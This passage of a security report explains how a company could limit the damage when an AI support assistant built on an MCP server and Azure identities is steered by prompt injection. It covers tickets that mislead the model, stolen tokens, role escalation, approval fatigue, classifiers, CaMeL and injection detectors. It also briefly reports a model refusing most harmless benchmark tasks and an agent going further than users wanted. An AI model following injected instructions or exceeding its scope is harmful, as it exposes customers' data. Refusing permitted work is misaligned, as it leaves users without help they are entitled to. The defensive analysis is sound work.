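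Employees also accumulate rights over time. Someone who moved from payroll to support and kept the old role would give the server payroll access on every ticket they handled. A separate managed identity for the support server would not carry those leftover rights. Since all support staff need the same account, the managed identity would protect the company at least as well as the on-behalf-of flow, although its logs would be less informative.

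The on-behalf-of flow also makes the server a more valuable target, because an intruder who took it over could collect the tokens of everyone who called it.

### Administrators

The main weakness of delegated rights appears when an administrator uses the assistant. Suppose an administrator who can read and change all the company's storage accounts opens a customer's ticket to find out why the assistant gave a poor answer. Under the on-behalf-of flow, the model reads a stranger's text while the server can act with the administrator's rights. The task requires read access to one account, but Azure checks the administrator's rights, which can be far broader. With the support team's managed identity, the same administrator would get no more access through the assistant than any other employee.

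The simplest precaution is for administrators to use a second account with ordinary support rights when they use the assistant. The company can also give the assistant a token with only a read scope, and the server should then refuse any tool that writes, whatever roles the administrator has. Such scopes usually describe operations, not individual storage accounts, so they wouldn't stop the assistant from reading the wrong storage account. To prevent that, the server would need a list of permitted storage accounts in addition to the user's rights.

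Incremental consent can weaken the limit. When a call lacks a scope, the server can return an error that names the missing permission, and the specification recommends that a client acting for a user try to obtain it. A misled model could therefore trigger a request to the administrator for write permission. An administrator who often sees such requests may approve this one without wondering why answering a ticket requires writing to storage.

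### Agents that run without a user

If the company also has the assistant sort new tickets overnight, no user is signed in. The server then has no user token to exchange, so the on-behalf-of flow can't work and the agent has to log in as itself.

OAuth supports this with client credentials, which let a program obtain a token in its own name. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes a November 2025 MCP extension that standardises this method for connections with no human involved. In Entra, the agent can use an agent identity, and the company assigns it app roles to limit what it may do at the MCP server. The server then needs its own identity to open the files. A managed identity with a read role on the support team's account is enough.

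Refresh tokens let a client obtain new access tokens without another sign-in, so a company that already uses the on-behalf-of flow could run the overnight job in an employee's name instead. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July 2026 revision clarifies the use of refresh tokens for long-running work. They are reasonable when an employee starts a long task and leaves before it finishes, but they are a poor fit for a permanent overnight job. The logs would name someone who was not working at the time, the job would gain new rights if that person were promoted, and it would probably stop working when the person left the company.

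The overnight job also needs a rule for calls its permissions don't cover. The specification lets a client acting on its own behalf either request more permissions or abort. Aborting is safer here, because the model has been reading strangers' tickets and nobody is there to judge whether it needs the extra access. The ticket can wait until an employee arrives in the morning.

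## Measuring the blast radius

To compare these identities, the company needs to know how much an attacker could do with each. It can write down the blast radius as a set of pairs of an action and a resource, such as reading files in the payroll account. *Enterprise UAMI Design in Azure*, a post on a Microsoft blog (AmitManchanda28, 2026), defines blast radius more loosely as the "potential impact scope" of a compromise. Pairs are more useful to someone approving a server, because two reviewers who count them separately should get the same number.

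Three actions cover most of the possible harm to stored files: reading, changing and deleting. The invented company has 12 storage accounts, which makes 3 × 12 = 36 pairs of action and account. The support assistant needs 1 of these pairs, and the three teams together need 6 if they only read files. Counting accounts alone would hide a large difference, because an identity that can only read files in 12 accounts and one that can also delete them would both score 12.

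### A steered model and a stolen token

If a ticket steers the model, the attacker still depends on a tool call. The server has to offer a suitable tool, accept the parameters and use an identity with the necessary rights. The pairs at risk are those that meet all three conditions:

steered model = pairs the tools offer ∩ pairs the parameters allow ∩ pairs the identity may use

The symbol ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common.

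If the attacker steals the server's access token, the requests go straight to Azure from the attacker's own computer. The list of tools and the parameter checks no longer limit anything:

stolen token = pairs the identity may use ∩ pairs at the service the token is for, until the token expires

Suppose the company's server offers a tool that reads files and accepts any account name. The tool covers 12 pairs, but the shared identity is allowed to use only 6 of them, so a steered model can use those 6. If the server ignores the account name the model supplies and always inserts the support team's account, a steered model can use only 1. Someone who steals the token can use 6 in either case.

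In some cases, a steered model could reach more than a token thief could. If the server's identity could also read a database, the model might use both the storage and database tools in one conversation, while a thief with a storage token could reach only storage. The advisory on CVE-2026-26118 doesn't specify which service the leaked token was for, so an operator should count the pairs for every service the server requests tokens for.

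Azure keeps a 24-hour cache for managed identities, so their tokens can also last longer than the usual 60 to 90 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*, nobody can force a refresh before a token expires. An older Microsoft post, *Understanding Azure MSI (Managed Service Identity) tokens & caching*, put the caching time at about 8 hours. Operators can't choose a shorter period, because Microsoft doesn't support configuring token lifetimes for managed identities (Entra Diff, 2025). It is safest to assume that a thief can use a stolen token for about a day.

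The set of pairs can grow during that day because, according to the same older post, Azure caches the token but not its check of the roles assigned directly to the identity. If an administrator gave the shared identity a reading role on a seventh account in the afternoon, someone who had stolen the token that morning could probably read that account too.

Some permissions also let a thief keep access after the token expires. Storage Blob Data Reader, the Microsoft role that lets the company's server read files, includes permission to obtain a user delegation key. Anyone who holds this key can sign links to files, and these links have their own expiry dates. The links grant only the read access the identity already had, but the operator shouldn't assume an incident ends when the token expires.

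An intruder who can run code on the server can get more than one token. According to Microsoft's recommendations, anyone who can run code on an Azure resource can use every identity attached to it. The intruder can request tokens for one service after another, and new ones when they expire. The blast radius is everything those identities are allowed to do, for as long as the intruder has access.

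### Headlines about the takeover of a whole tenant

Microsoft's advisory on CVE-2026-26118 supports counting by identity. According to the copy GCVE published as *MSRC_CVE-2026-26118* (2026), a successful attacker obtains the permissions of the server's managed identity but "does not gain broader tenant-level or administrator permissions". A tenant is an organisation's entire Entra directory, including its users and programs. Azure subscriptions are attached to it.

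Some coverage describes much greater damage. PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server* has "Azure Tenant Takeover" in its headline, next to the same CVE number. In a March 17 press release, Token Security (2026) announced a conference talk on how stolen cloud credentials "can lead to full Azure tenant compromise".

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the CVE with Token Security's separate flaw. The press release doesn't mention the CVE, but PolicyLayer, which sells access controls for MCP tools, uses the CVE's number for Token Security's flaw. That flaw let an intruder run commands on the server, which gives more access than one leaked token would.

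Even so, neither flaw adds rights to the identity. PolicyLayer acknowledges in its text that the stolen credentials carried "whatever Azure permissions the server's identity held", so the headline is accurate only for a server whose identity can administer the tenant. That requires more than a powerful role on a subscription, because Entra has separate administrator roles for the directory.

A server can have an administrator's access if an administrator runs a copy on their own machine, where it uses their login, or places an administrator's credentials in a remote server's configuration. An intruder who took over the invented company's server could read files in 6 storage accounts. That would be a serious breach, but the intruder couldn't create users or switch off the company's other systems.

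### Listing what the identity may do

Both formulas depend on the set of pairs the identity may use, which an operator can work out from Azure's own records. Microsoft's *List Azure role assignments using Azure CLI* describes a command that lists an identity's role assignments. By default, it shows only those made for the current subscription as a whole. Separate options add assignments on individual resources, on levels above the subscription, and to groups that the identity belongs to. Without these options, the list could be empty for an identity that can read the payroll account.

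The operator should repeat the search in every subscription the company has. The list covers only Azure roles, so it leaves out rights the identity holds elsewhere, such as app roles in another program or a user account inside a database.

The operator then replaces each broad scope with the resources inside it, so a role on a subscription becomes a role on each of its storage accounts. Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* explains that narrow scopes limit the resources at risk if someone compromises the identity. A broad scope also covers resources that don't exist yet. If the company opened a thirteenth account next month, an identity with a role on the whole subscription would have access to it from the start.

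The number of role assignments is a poor substitute for the number of pairs. Microsoft's recommendations compare four virtual machines that each have their own identity with four that share one. Giving all four access to two storage accounts takes eight assignments with separate identities and two with a shared identity, although the machines end up with the same access. One assignment for a whole subscription can also grant far more access than six assignments on individual storage accounts.

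### Roles that give more than their names suggest

The Reader role covers the management side of a storage account, but not the files in it. Contributor is also a management role, but it includes the right to obtain the account's access keys, which give full access to the files.

Microsoft's *Use the Azure Storage resource provider to access management resources* lists several roles with this right:

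| Role | Can it obtain account keys? |
|---|---|
| Owner | Yes |
| Contributor | Yes |
| Storage Account Contributor | Yes |
| Virtual Machine Contributor | Yes |
| User Access Administrator | Not directly, but it can assign itself any role |
| Reader | No |

Virtual Machine Contributor is the surprising entry in the table, because Microsoft describes it as a role for managing virtual machines but not the storage accounts they use. The table omits Reader and Data Access, which, despite its name, allows both reading and writing of all data through the keys, according to Microsoft's description. A shorter list in another Microsoft guide includes that role but omits Virtual Machine Contributor. Since the lists differ, an operator should check each role's definition for the permission to list keys (`listKeys`) and not rely on the role's name.

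Account keys also get around the two limits on a stolen token. A token for Azure's management service doesn't open files, but if its identity is allowed to list account keys, a thief can use the token to get one. The key opens the files without a token and works until somebody replaces it. Elastic's *Azure Storage Account Keys Accessed by Privileged User* reports that the ransomware group Storm-0501 retrieved storage keys through compromised identities with high-privilege roles.

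A role's access to files can depend on the storage account's settings. In Microsoft Q&A's *can "storage account contributor" role Read, write, and delete Azure Storage containers*, a user describes a test in which the Storage Account Contributor role gave access to files only while access keys were enabled. The operator should therefore check this setting before counting the files an identity can reach. But an identity that can manage the account might be able to turn the keys back on, and could delete the whole account with its files either way.

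Read-only roles can also be too broad. Conference Intel's *Permission Impossible* summarises a 2025 talk by Ariel Simon, a researcher at Token Security, who found ten built-in roles that let users read the management information of all Azure resources. One was Log Analytics Reader, despite a name that suggests access only to logs. Simon combined this access with a flaw in one of Azure's interfaces to go from being a read-only cloud user to controlling a company's internal network. This chain is unusual, but it is a good reason not to treat management information as harmless.

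### Rights that lead to further rights

Some roles let an identity extend its own access. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles* lists three that let their holder assign roles: Owner, User Access Administrator and Role Based Access Control Administrator. If the server's identity holds one of them without conditions, the operator should include every action on every resource within that role's scope in the blast radius, even if the identity holds no other role.

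An identity can also gain access by changing another program. In Microsoft's example, a user called Alice has no access to a storage account, but she is allowed to run code in a program whose managed identity can read and write to it. Her code can use that identity, so she can read and write to the account too. A Contributor on a subscription can do the same with every program it can change, and some of those programs may have access to resources in other subscriptions.

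The operator therefore has to count in rounds, starting with the pairs that the identity's roles grant directly. In each round, the operator adds whatever the current set makes available, such as files that a key opens or rights that belong to another program's identity. The count is complete when a round adds nothing. This usually takes a single round for an identity with only Reader and Storage Blob Data Reader on one account, but it can take days for a Contributor on a large subscription. In that case, the operator may reasonably stop early and conclude that the identity has too many rights.

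### The count for the invented company

The table below applies this method to five arrangements. The number of accounts the company has and its employees' rights are invented. Only the roles in the third row come from a real deployment, the template Microsoft publishes for connecting its MCP server to Foundry. All 12 accounts are assumed to be in one subscription and to have access keys enabled.

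| Identity the server acts with | Accounts | Actions on files | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed identity with Contributor on the whole subscription | 12 | Read, change, delete | 36 |
| Managed identity shared by three teams, with read-only roles | 6 | Read | 6 |
| Managed identity with the roles in Microsoft's template | 1 | Read | 1 |
| On-behalf-of flow, called by a support employee | 1 | Read | 1 |
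| On-behalf-of flow, called by an administrator | 12 | Read, change, delete | 36 |

Replacing Contributor with a read-only role on all 12 accounts would remove 24 of the 36 pairs. Limiting that role to the 6 accounts the teams need would remove another 6, and giving the support team its own identity would remove 5 more. The company should probably start with the read-only role, because it removes the most pairs and none of the three teams would lose anything it uses.

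These are the pairs each identity may use, but a steered model can do less if the server is well configured. If the company offered only tools that read files and the server always inserted the support team's account name, a steered model could use at most 1 pair in every row. The difference between an identity with 1 pair and one with 36 would then matter only if the parameter check failed or someone stole the token or took over the server.

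The two on-behalf-of rows describe the same server at different moments, because its rights change with each caller. Suppose 20 support employees with one pair each and one administrator with 36 pairs use it. The average is (20 × 1 + 36) ÷ 21, or about 2.7 pairs per user, which doesn't match either kind of user. An intruder who controls the server while all of them are using it can collect everyone's rights. The total is 36 pairs, because the support employees all have the same pair and the administrator has it too. When deciding whether to approve the server, the company should use the rights of the server's most powerful caller.

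Microsoft's template grants read-only roles on one account only because its installer asks for one account. A company that copies the template and later adds accounts by hand can't rely on the original count. Microsoft's template for Copilot Studio, another of its products for building agents, gives the server's managed identity the Reader role on the whole subscription, according to Microsoft's instructions. In the invented company, that identity could see the settings of all 12 accounts and everything else in the subscription, but couldn't open any files. The table would show a count of 0 for that identity, even though an attacker could use the identity to list targets.

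In the setup from the same Copilot Studio guide, the server makes its tool calls with the managed identity, so the operator has to check that identity and count its rights. The operator also enables a setting called "on-behalf-of login", which applies to the connection between Copilot Studio and the server. Despite its name, the setting does not make the server act with the user's rights.

### The same count on AWS and Google Cloud

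Counting pairs of actions and resources also works on other clouds. According to AWS, Amazon's managed MCP servers act with the caller's own credentials, and the caller needs the same permissions as for a direct request. Each caller therefore has a separate count, as in the on-behalf-of rows.

According to AWS, its managed MCP servers label every request they send to another AWS service, and an administrator can write rules that depend on the label. A company could, for example, refuse all deletions that come through these servers and still let its employees delete files directly. Such rules limit what a model steered by prompt injection can do, but they don't restrict a thief who uses an employee's stolen AWS credentials to send requests directly, because those requests carry no label.

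An operator who relies on such rules should check that they are up to date. AWS has changed how it authorises MCP requests, and rules that blocked access under the older permission names no longer have any effect, so a count that relies on them would be too low.

In Google Cloud, a service account takes the place of the managed identity, and roles pass down from the organisation to folders, projects and individual resources. The operator can expand scopes in the same way but has to look for different indirect routes, such as the Service Account Token Creator role, which lets an identity obtain tokens for other service accounts.

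### What the count leaves out

The pairs in a count can differ greatly in importance. Reading the payroll account could expose every employee's salary and bank details, while reading an account that holds only published product manuals would expose nothing confidential. The 1 account that the support assistant needs contains customers' invoices and may be more sensitive than several of the others combined, so a blast radius of 1 account in 12 could represent more than a twelfth of the possible damage. The company can list the most sensitive content beside each account, which is more informative than adding up sensitivity scores.

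An account may also be too large a unit to count. If the support team keeps invoices, contracts and complaints in separate containers of one account, a reading role on the account covers all three. Azure lets an administrator assign the role for a single container, as in the example in Microsoft's guide to scopes. This change would reduce the number of readable containers from three to one, but the number of accounts would stay at one.

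Readable files can contain secrets that give access to other systems. If someone has saved a configuration file with a database password in the support team's account, an attacker who can read the file may also be able to change the database. Azure's role assignments don't show this, so an operator has to search the files for passwords and keys. Old credentials are worth checking too, since many stay valid for years, as GitGuardian's retest showed. The operator then has to count what each working credential can reach, because it may give a read-only identity write access to another system.

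An attack is more likely when more programs use the same identity. AmitManchanda28 describes companies that use one managed identity for both development and production systems. An intruder who breaks into a poorly protected test program can then get a token that gives access to production data. Each additional program gives an attacker another way to reach the identity's pairs but doesn't change the pairs themselves, so the operator should record the programs next to the count.

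Finally, reading a file and getting its contents out of the company are separate steps. A thief with a stolen token receives the files directly. An outbound filter on the server, which SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26118* also recommends, can stop a token from leaving but doesn't affect requests from the thief's own computer. Whether a customer who has steered the model receives the file depends on where the assistant's output goes. If the assistant only shows internal notes to employees, the payroll file may get no further than an employee's screen. If it can send replies without review, the same single pair is enough to deliver the file to the customer.

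## Limiting what a steered model can set in motion

Even if the support assistant's identity can read only one storage account, a misled model could open any customer's invoice in that account. Azure would allow the request because the role assignment doesn't distinguish between customers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The company therefore also needs controls that act before a tool call reaches the server.

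### Offering fewer tools

The easiest control is to remove the tools the assistant doesn't need, since a malicious ticket can't make the model call a tool that isn't there. The support assistant needs only the tool that reads a file, not the ones that list storage accounts and create containers. The server should also refuse calls to the removed tools, because hiding a tool from the model doesn't stop another program from calling it by name.

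A read-only mode filters the list more crudely, by blocking every operation that changes something. In the invented company, it would back up the read-only roles if an administrator later gave the identity a broader role by mistake. It wouldn't stop the assistant from reading a confidential file and passing on the contents, which is the company's main risk.

A short tool list can permit more than it seems to. For example, allowing the default storage tool on Microsoft's server allows every operation grouped under it. Tools that are harmless individually can also cause harm when combined. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that sorts a user's files with two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An attacker's text could still lead it to move sensitive files to a public network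 drive.

The NSA advises operators to group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. If the support team also wanted web search, the company could put it in a second assistant that has no access to invoices. Employees would have to switch between the two, but a web page could no longer influence calls to the storage server.

### Asking a person to approve

According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the client should show a person the tool's inputs before they approve a call. The inputs are often not enough to judge the call. If the assistant asks to open a file named after an invoice number, the employee can't tell whose invoice it is. The approval prompt should name the customer the file belongs to next to the customer who wrote the ticket. Before approving a reply, the employee needs to see the full text, the recipient and a list of the files the assistant opened to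 write it. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, a vigilant user can miss data hidden in a message that looks normal.

The best figures on how people handle approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

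Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was using the study to justify a change to its product. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers all worked in the same kind of environment.

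Suppose a support employee handles 40 tickets a day and the assistant opens three files for each. If the employee had to approve every read, they would get 120 prompts a day and would probably be clicking without reading by the afternoon. Requiring approval only for replies would reduce this to 40 prompts, each at the point where data leaves the company. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The users who rejected plans seem to have read them, though some may have just wanted a different plan.

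### Replacing the person with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts calls into safe and dangerous, approves or blocks each call in the user's place. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so 110 got past both. Whoever runs an MCP server should therefore check which mode the host uses rather than assume that a person approves the calls.

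Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the model's tool calls but withholds tool results, so that an attacker's text in those results can't influence it directly. However, if the support assistant's model received the ticket as a tool result, the classifier wouldn't get the customer's request, so it couldn't distinguish the right invoice's file name from a planted one.

The classifier works in two stages. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged calls, which reduced false alarms to 0.4%, but it also clears some dangerous calls by mistake. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to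 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Claude Code's own tools for reading files skip the classifier because they can't change anything. That makes sense for a programmer working on their own code, but a company that copied the rule for its support assistant would exempt calls that could expose a customer's invoice.

### Gateways that apply fixed rules

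A policy gateway is a proxy that allows or refuses each tool call according to written rules. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, defines the order of the checks. The gateway first refuses any tool on a deny list. If the operator has set an allow list, it then refuses any tool not on it. For tools marked as sensitive, it calls an approval function and blocks the call unless it is approved. Last, it checks whether the agent has used up its quota of calls.

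A persuasive ticket has no effect on such rules, so misconfiguration is the more likely cause of failure. Under the draft's principles, unknown agents start with no access to tools, but an empty allow list permits all of them. An operator who installs the gateway and never fills in the list has therefore restricted very little. A gateway also provides no protection if the server accepts calls that bypass it.

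The allow and deny lists contain only tool names, so they can't express a rule such as "may read files, but only in this account". The approval function can, because it receives the tool's name, the agent's identity and the parameters. The company could write this function to decide without asking a person, enforcing a separate list of accounts for each caller.

The same mechanism could restrict the assistant to one customer's files, which would put David C's rule about dropping privileges into practice. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest preventing the model from accessing any other user's data during a session. The invented company could keep each customer's documents in a separate folder. The host would take the customer's number from the ticket system's own records and send it to the gateway separately from the parameters the model supplies, and the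 gateway would refuse requests for files in any other folder. A ticket could still influence which of the customer's own invoices the assistant opens, but that is harmless.

The company would have to sort its files by customer and add a shared folder for documents such as price lists. The rule also depends on the ticket system verifying who wrote each ticket. If anyone can submit a ticket by email under another customer's address, the gateway will open the wrong customer's folder.

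Microsoft's draft also describes a fingerprint of each tool's description and schema, which reveals when either one changes. The fingerprint would have exposed the switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it can't detect a description that was malicious from the start.

### Designs in which untrusted text can't choose the action

A gateway judges each call after the model has composed it. Another approach is to arrange the system so that an outsider's text never influences the choice of call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They describe six patterns:

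| Pattern | How the system handles untrusted text | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text | The parameters of those calls and the text they send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
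| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles its answers without seeing them | The content of the answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives, and the program calls the tools | The values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The first step, such as a database query |

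All six make the agent less flexible. With an action selector, the support assistant could offer "open this customer's latest invoice" as a fixed action, but it couldn't answer an unforeseen question. Map-reduce would suit many tickets better. One model would read the ticket and return only an invoice number, and the system would reject anything that isn't a number. This check would block instructions hidden in the ticket but would still accept another customer's invoice number.

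### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a code-then-execute design that also checks the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it closes a gap in the dual LLM pattern he had proposed two years earlier. In that pattern, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, but an attacker can still change its answer, such as the email address the system will send a document to.

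Applied to the support assistant, CaMeL would work like this:

1. An employee asks for help with a ticket about an invoice. The planning model receives this request but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the ticket, finds out which invoice the customer means, opens that invoice and drafts a reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the ticket, it attaches a label recording where the text came from and who may read it.
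3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns an invoice number. The interpreter keeps the number in a variable, carries over the ticket's label and doesn't show the number to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the parameters and their labels against a policy. The company could, for instance, prohibit opening an invoice that belongs to someone other than the ticket's author.
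5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter makes it and labels the result. Otherwise, it refuses the call or asks the user.

CaMeL's documentation calls the labels "capabilities", but they differ from the capabilities Hardy preferred, because holding one doesn't by itself grant access to anything.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) says that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable. It can't send instructions back to the planning model. But the main danger for the support assistant is a wrong invoice number, and only the policy in step 4 would stop that. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain these policies. Here, the company would need the same rule about customers' folders that it could enforce in a gateway.

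### CaMeL's results and costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent hands tasks to others. It switched off all policies, so the results show the effect of separating plan from data alone. Each model faced 949 tasks containing an attack. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

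All the remaining successes occurred because one agent had put text from a tool result into its instructions to another agent, which treated those instructions as trusted. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel and reduced the success rate to zero. If the company's assistant delegates work to a second agent, protecting each agent separately will not be enough.

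CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On another benchmark, with 112 professional tasks, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt. CaMeL also needs better documentation than most tools have, because the planning model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it. MCP allows servers to publish the format of their output but doesn't require it.

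For a company using a strong model, CaMeL's measured benefit looks small compared with this drawback. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Fable 5's rate may also be low because the model refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks, which left attackers fewer tasks to hijack.

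The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so even a new attack can't add a tool call to the program. This matters a lot for an agent that can make payments or delete databases, and less for an assistant that reads one customer's invoices.

### Two quick tests

Someone who has to approve a server may not have time to study these designs, but two rules of thumb help to identify the most dangerous combinations. One is the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) points out that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, so a user can complete the trifecta even if no vendor has made a mistake.

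Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Because the third property includes changing state, the rule also covers an agent that can destroy data but can't leak it.

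The difference shows in four possible versions of the support assistant, all of which read tickets and invoices:

| Version | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Sends replies without review | Complete | Broken |
| Drafts replies that an employee checks | Broken up only if the employee checks properly | Satisfied through supervision |
| Shows notes to employees only | Incomplete | Satisfied |
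| Shows notes to employees only, but can delete files | Incomplete | Broken |

One solution in Meta's example of an email assistant is to let the assistant write only to trusted recipients. That wouldn't work here, because the reply goes to the customer who wrote the ticket, and that customer may be the attacker. The version with internal notes avoids the problem if the notes stay internal. Willison warns that even a link can carry data out if the user clicks it, so the host should show the notes as plain text. This version would suit the overnight job, which has no employee to check its replies.

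Both tests ignore scale. An assistant that can read 1 customer's folder gets the same result as one that can read all 12 storage accounts, so the blast radius still has to be measured separately. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Trained models and injection detectors

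Besides training the model to resist injected instructions, a developer can add an injection detector, a separate program or model that checks text for such instructions before the main model reads it. Claude Code has one that scans tool results. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the model's context but still passes on the text, so it only helps if the model acts on the warning.

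The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic in July 2026. It connected the models to a web browser through MCP tools, which makes the test more relevant to MCP than most. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a comparable review mode on, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

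The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. In the mode without safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks on these models succeeded, or about 2 in 2,160. The effect of a review mode is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without review and OpenAI's review stopped about two thirds of those. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the results have the same limitation as Gray Swan's.

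*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that published filters failed under adaptive testing. Willison distrusts products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Anthropic replies, in effect, that layers add up, because an attack has to get past the detector, mislead the model and then produce a call that the classifier accepts. That is true as long as the layers don't all miss the same attacks. A detector is a reasonable addition if the company would be safe enough without it.

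### How scoring changes a detector's results

Operators who want a detector will find it hard to compare products. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show why in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, an audit of their own system, CASCADE. CASCADE checks text against fixed rules, then compares it with known examples, and can also use a language model. It then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. The researchers ran it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless texts.

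Detection rates normally allow only two outcomes, so someone has to decide whether a referral counts as a detection:

| What counts as a detection | Malicious texts detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or referring | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocking only | 0.80% | 1.51% |
| Blocking only, with the language model's review | 42.28% | 4.73% |

The first two rows describe the same run, in which CASCADE blocked 51 texts, allowed 1,525 and sent 3,424 (68.5%) to a person. A vendor could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95% or a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but a customer would not get both from the same product without human work. Adding the language model doesn't change the first row, although the system then blocks 1,543 texts by itself.

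The score also depended on the test texts, almost two thirds of which were placed inside one of five fixed wrappers. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without a wrapper, the wrapper raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0% and reduced false alarms from 21.2% to 3.2%. Real tickets don't arrive in these wrappers, so the company shouldn't expect the better figures.

Nearly all real tickets are harmless, so false alarms matter more than they appear to in a test where 70% of the texts are malicious. At CASCADE's rates without the language model, 1,000 harmless tickets would produce about 102 referrals and 15 wrongful blocks. One of the harmless texts it blocked was a question about resetting a forgotten password, which a support team probably gets every day. An employee reviewing the referrals would soon learn that almost all of them were harmless, and would then be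 in much the same position as Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth prompt.

Of six other MCP defences the audit examined, only three reported a usable false alarm rate. Before buying a detector, the company should ask how many of its own tickets the product would block, how many it would refer to a person, and how the vendor counted the referrals. A trial on a week of old tickets would answer the first two questions better than a benchmark would.

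### What the invented company should do first

The company should first remove all of the assistant's tools except the one that reads files, and have the server itself insert the support team's account name. These changes take little time, remove nothing the employees use, and work even if the model is completely misled.

Next, it should limit each call to the files of the customer who wrote the ticket. This takes more work than any other step except CaMeL, but it removes most of the harm that remains. A successful injection could then retrieve only documents that the customer is entitled to see, so the model's resistance to attacks would matter much less.

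Human review comes third, and only for outgoing replies. The employee can catch mistakes that no folder rule covers, such as a false promise of a refund or an internal comment that someone saved with the customer's files. But the company shouldn't rely on this check to stop an attack, because so few testers refused a dangerous command. Asking employees to approve every file as well would probably make them worse at checking the replies.

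A current model and the host's built-in detector are worth having from the first day because they require almost no work. They rank below the other measures because nobody knows how well they will resist the next attack. A separate detector can wait until a trial shows that the support team can handle its false alarms.

CaMeL is the lowest-priority defense for this assistant. With one reading tool and one customer's files, an attacker has few other actions to choose from, so the assistant would complete fewer tasks for little extra safety. The company should reconsider CaMeL if it lets the assistant issue refunds, delete files or send replies unsupervised.

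## Recording tool calls and responding to suspected misuse

Suppose a support employee at the invented company finds another customer's invoice in a draft reply. A ticket may have misled the model, or the model may have opened the wrong file. The draft looks the same either way, so an investigator can only find out what happened if the company was already recording what the model read and what the server did next.

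### What to record

MCP doesn't record tool calls by itself. The specification gives basic guidance on logging and leaves the rest to whoever builds the server. The NSA found that many implementations log nothing, or only minimal operational data. It recommends logging every tool call and every use of the model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a short value computed from data, and identical data always gives the same hash.

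No single program in the invented company handles all this information, so the company has to collect it in several places:

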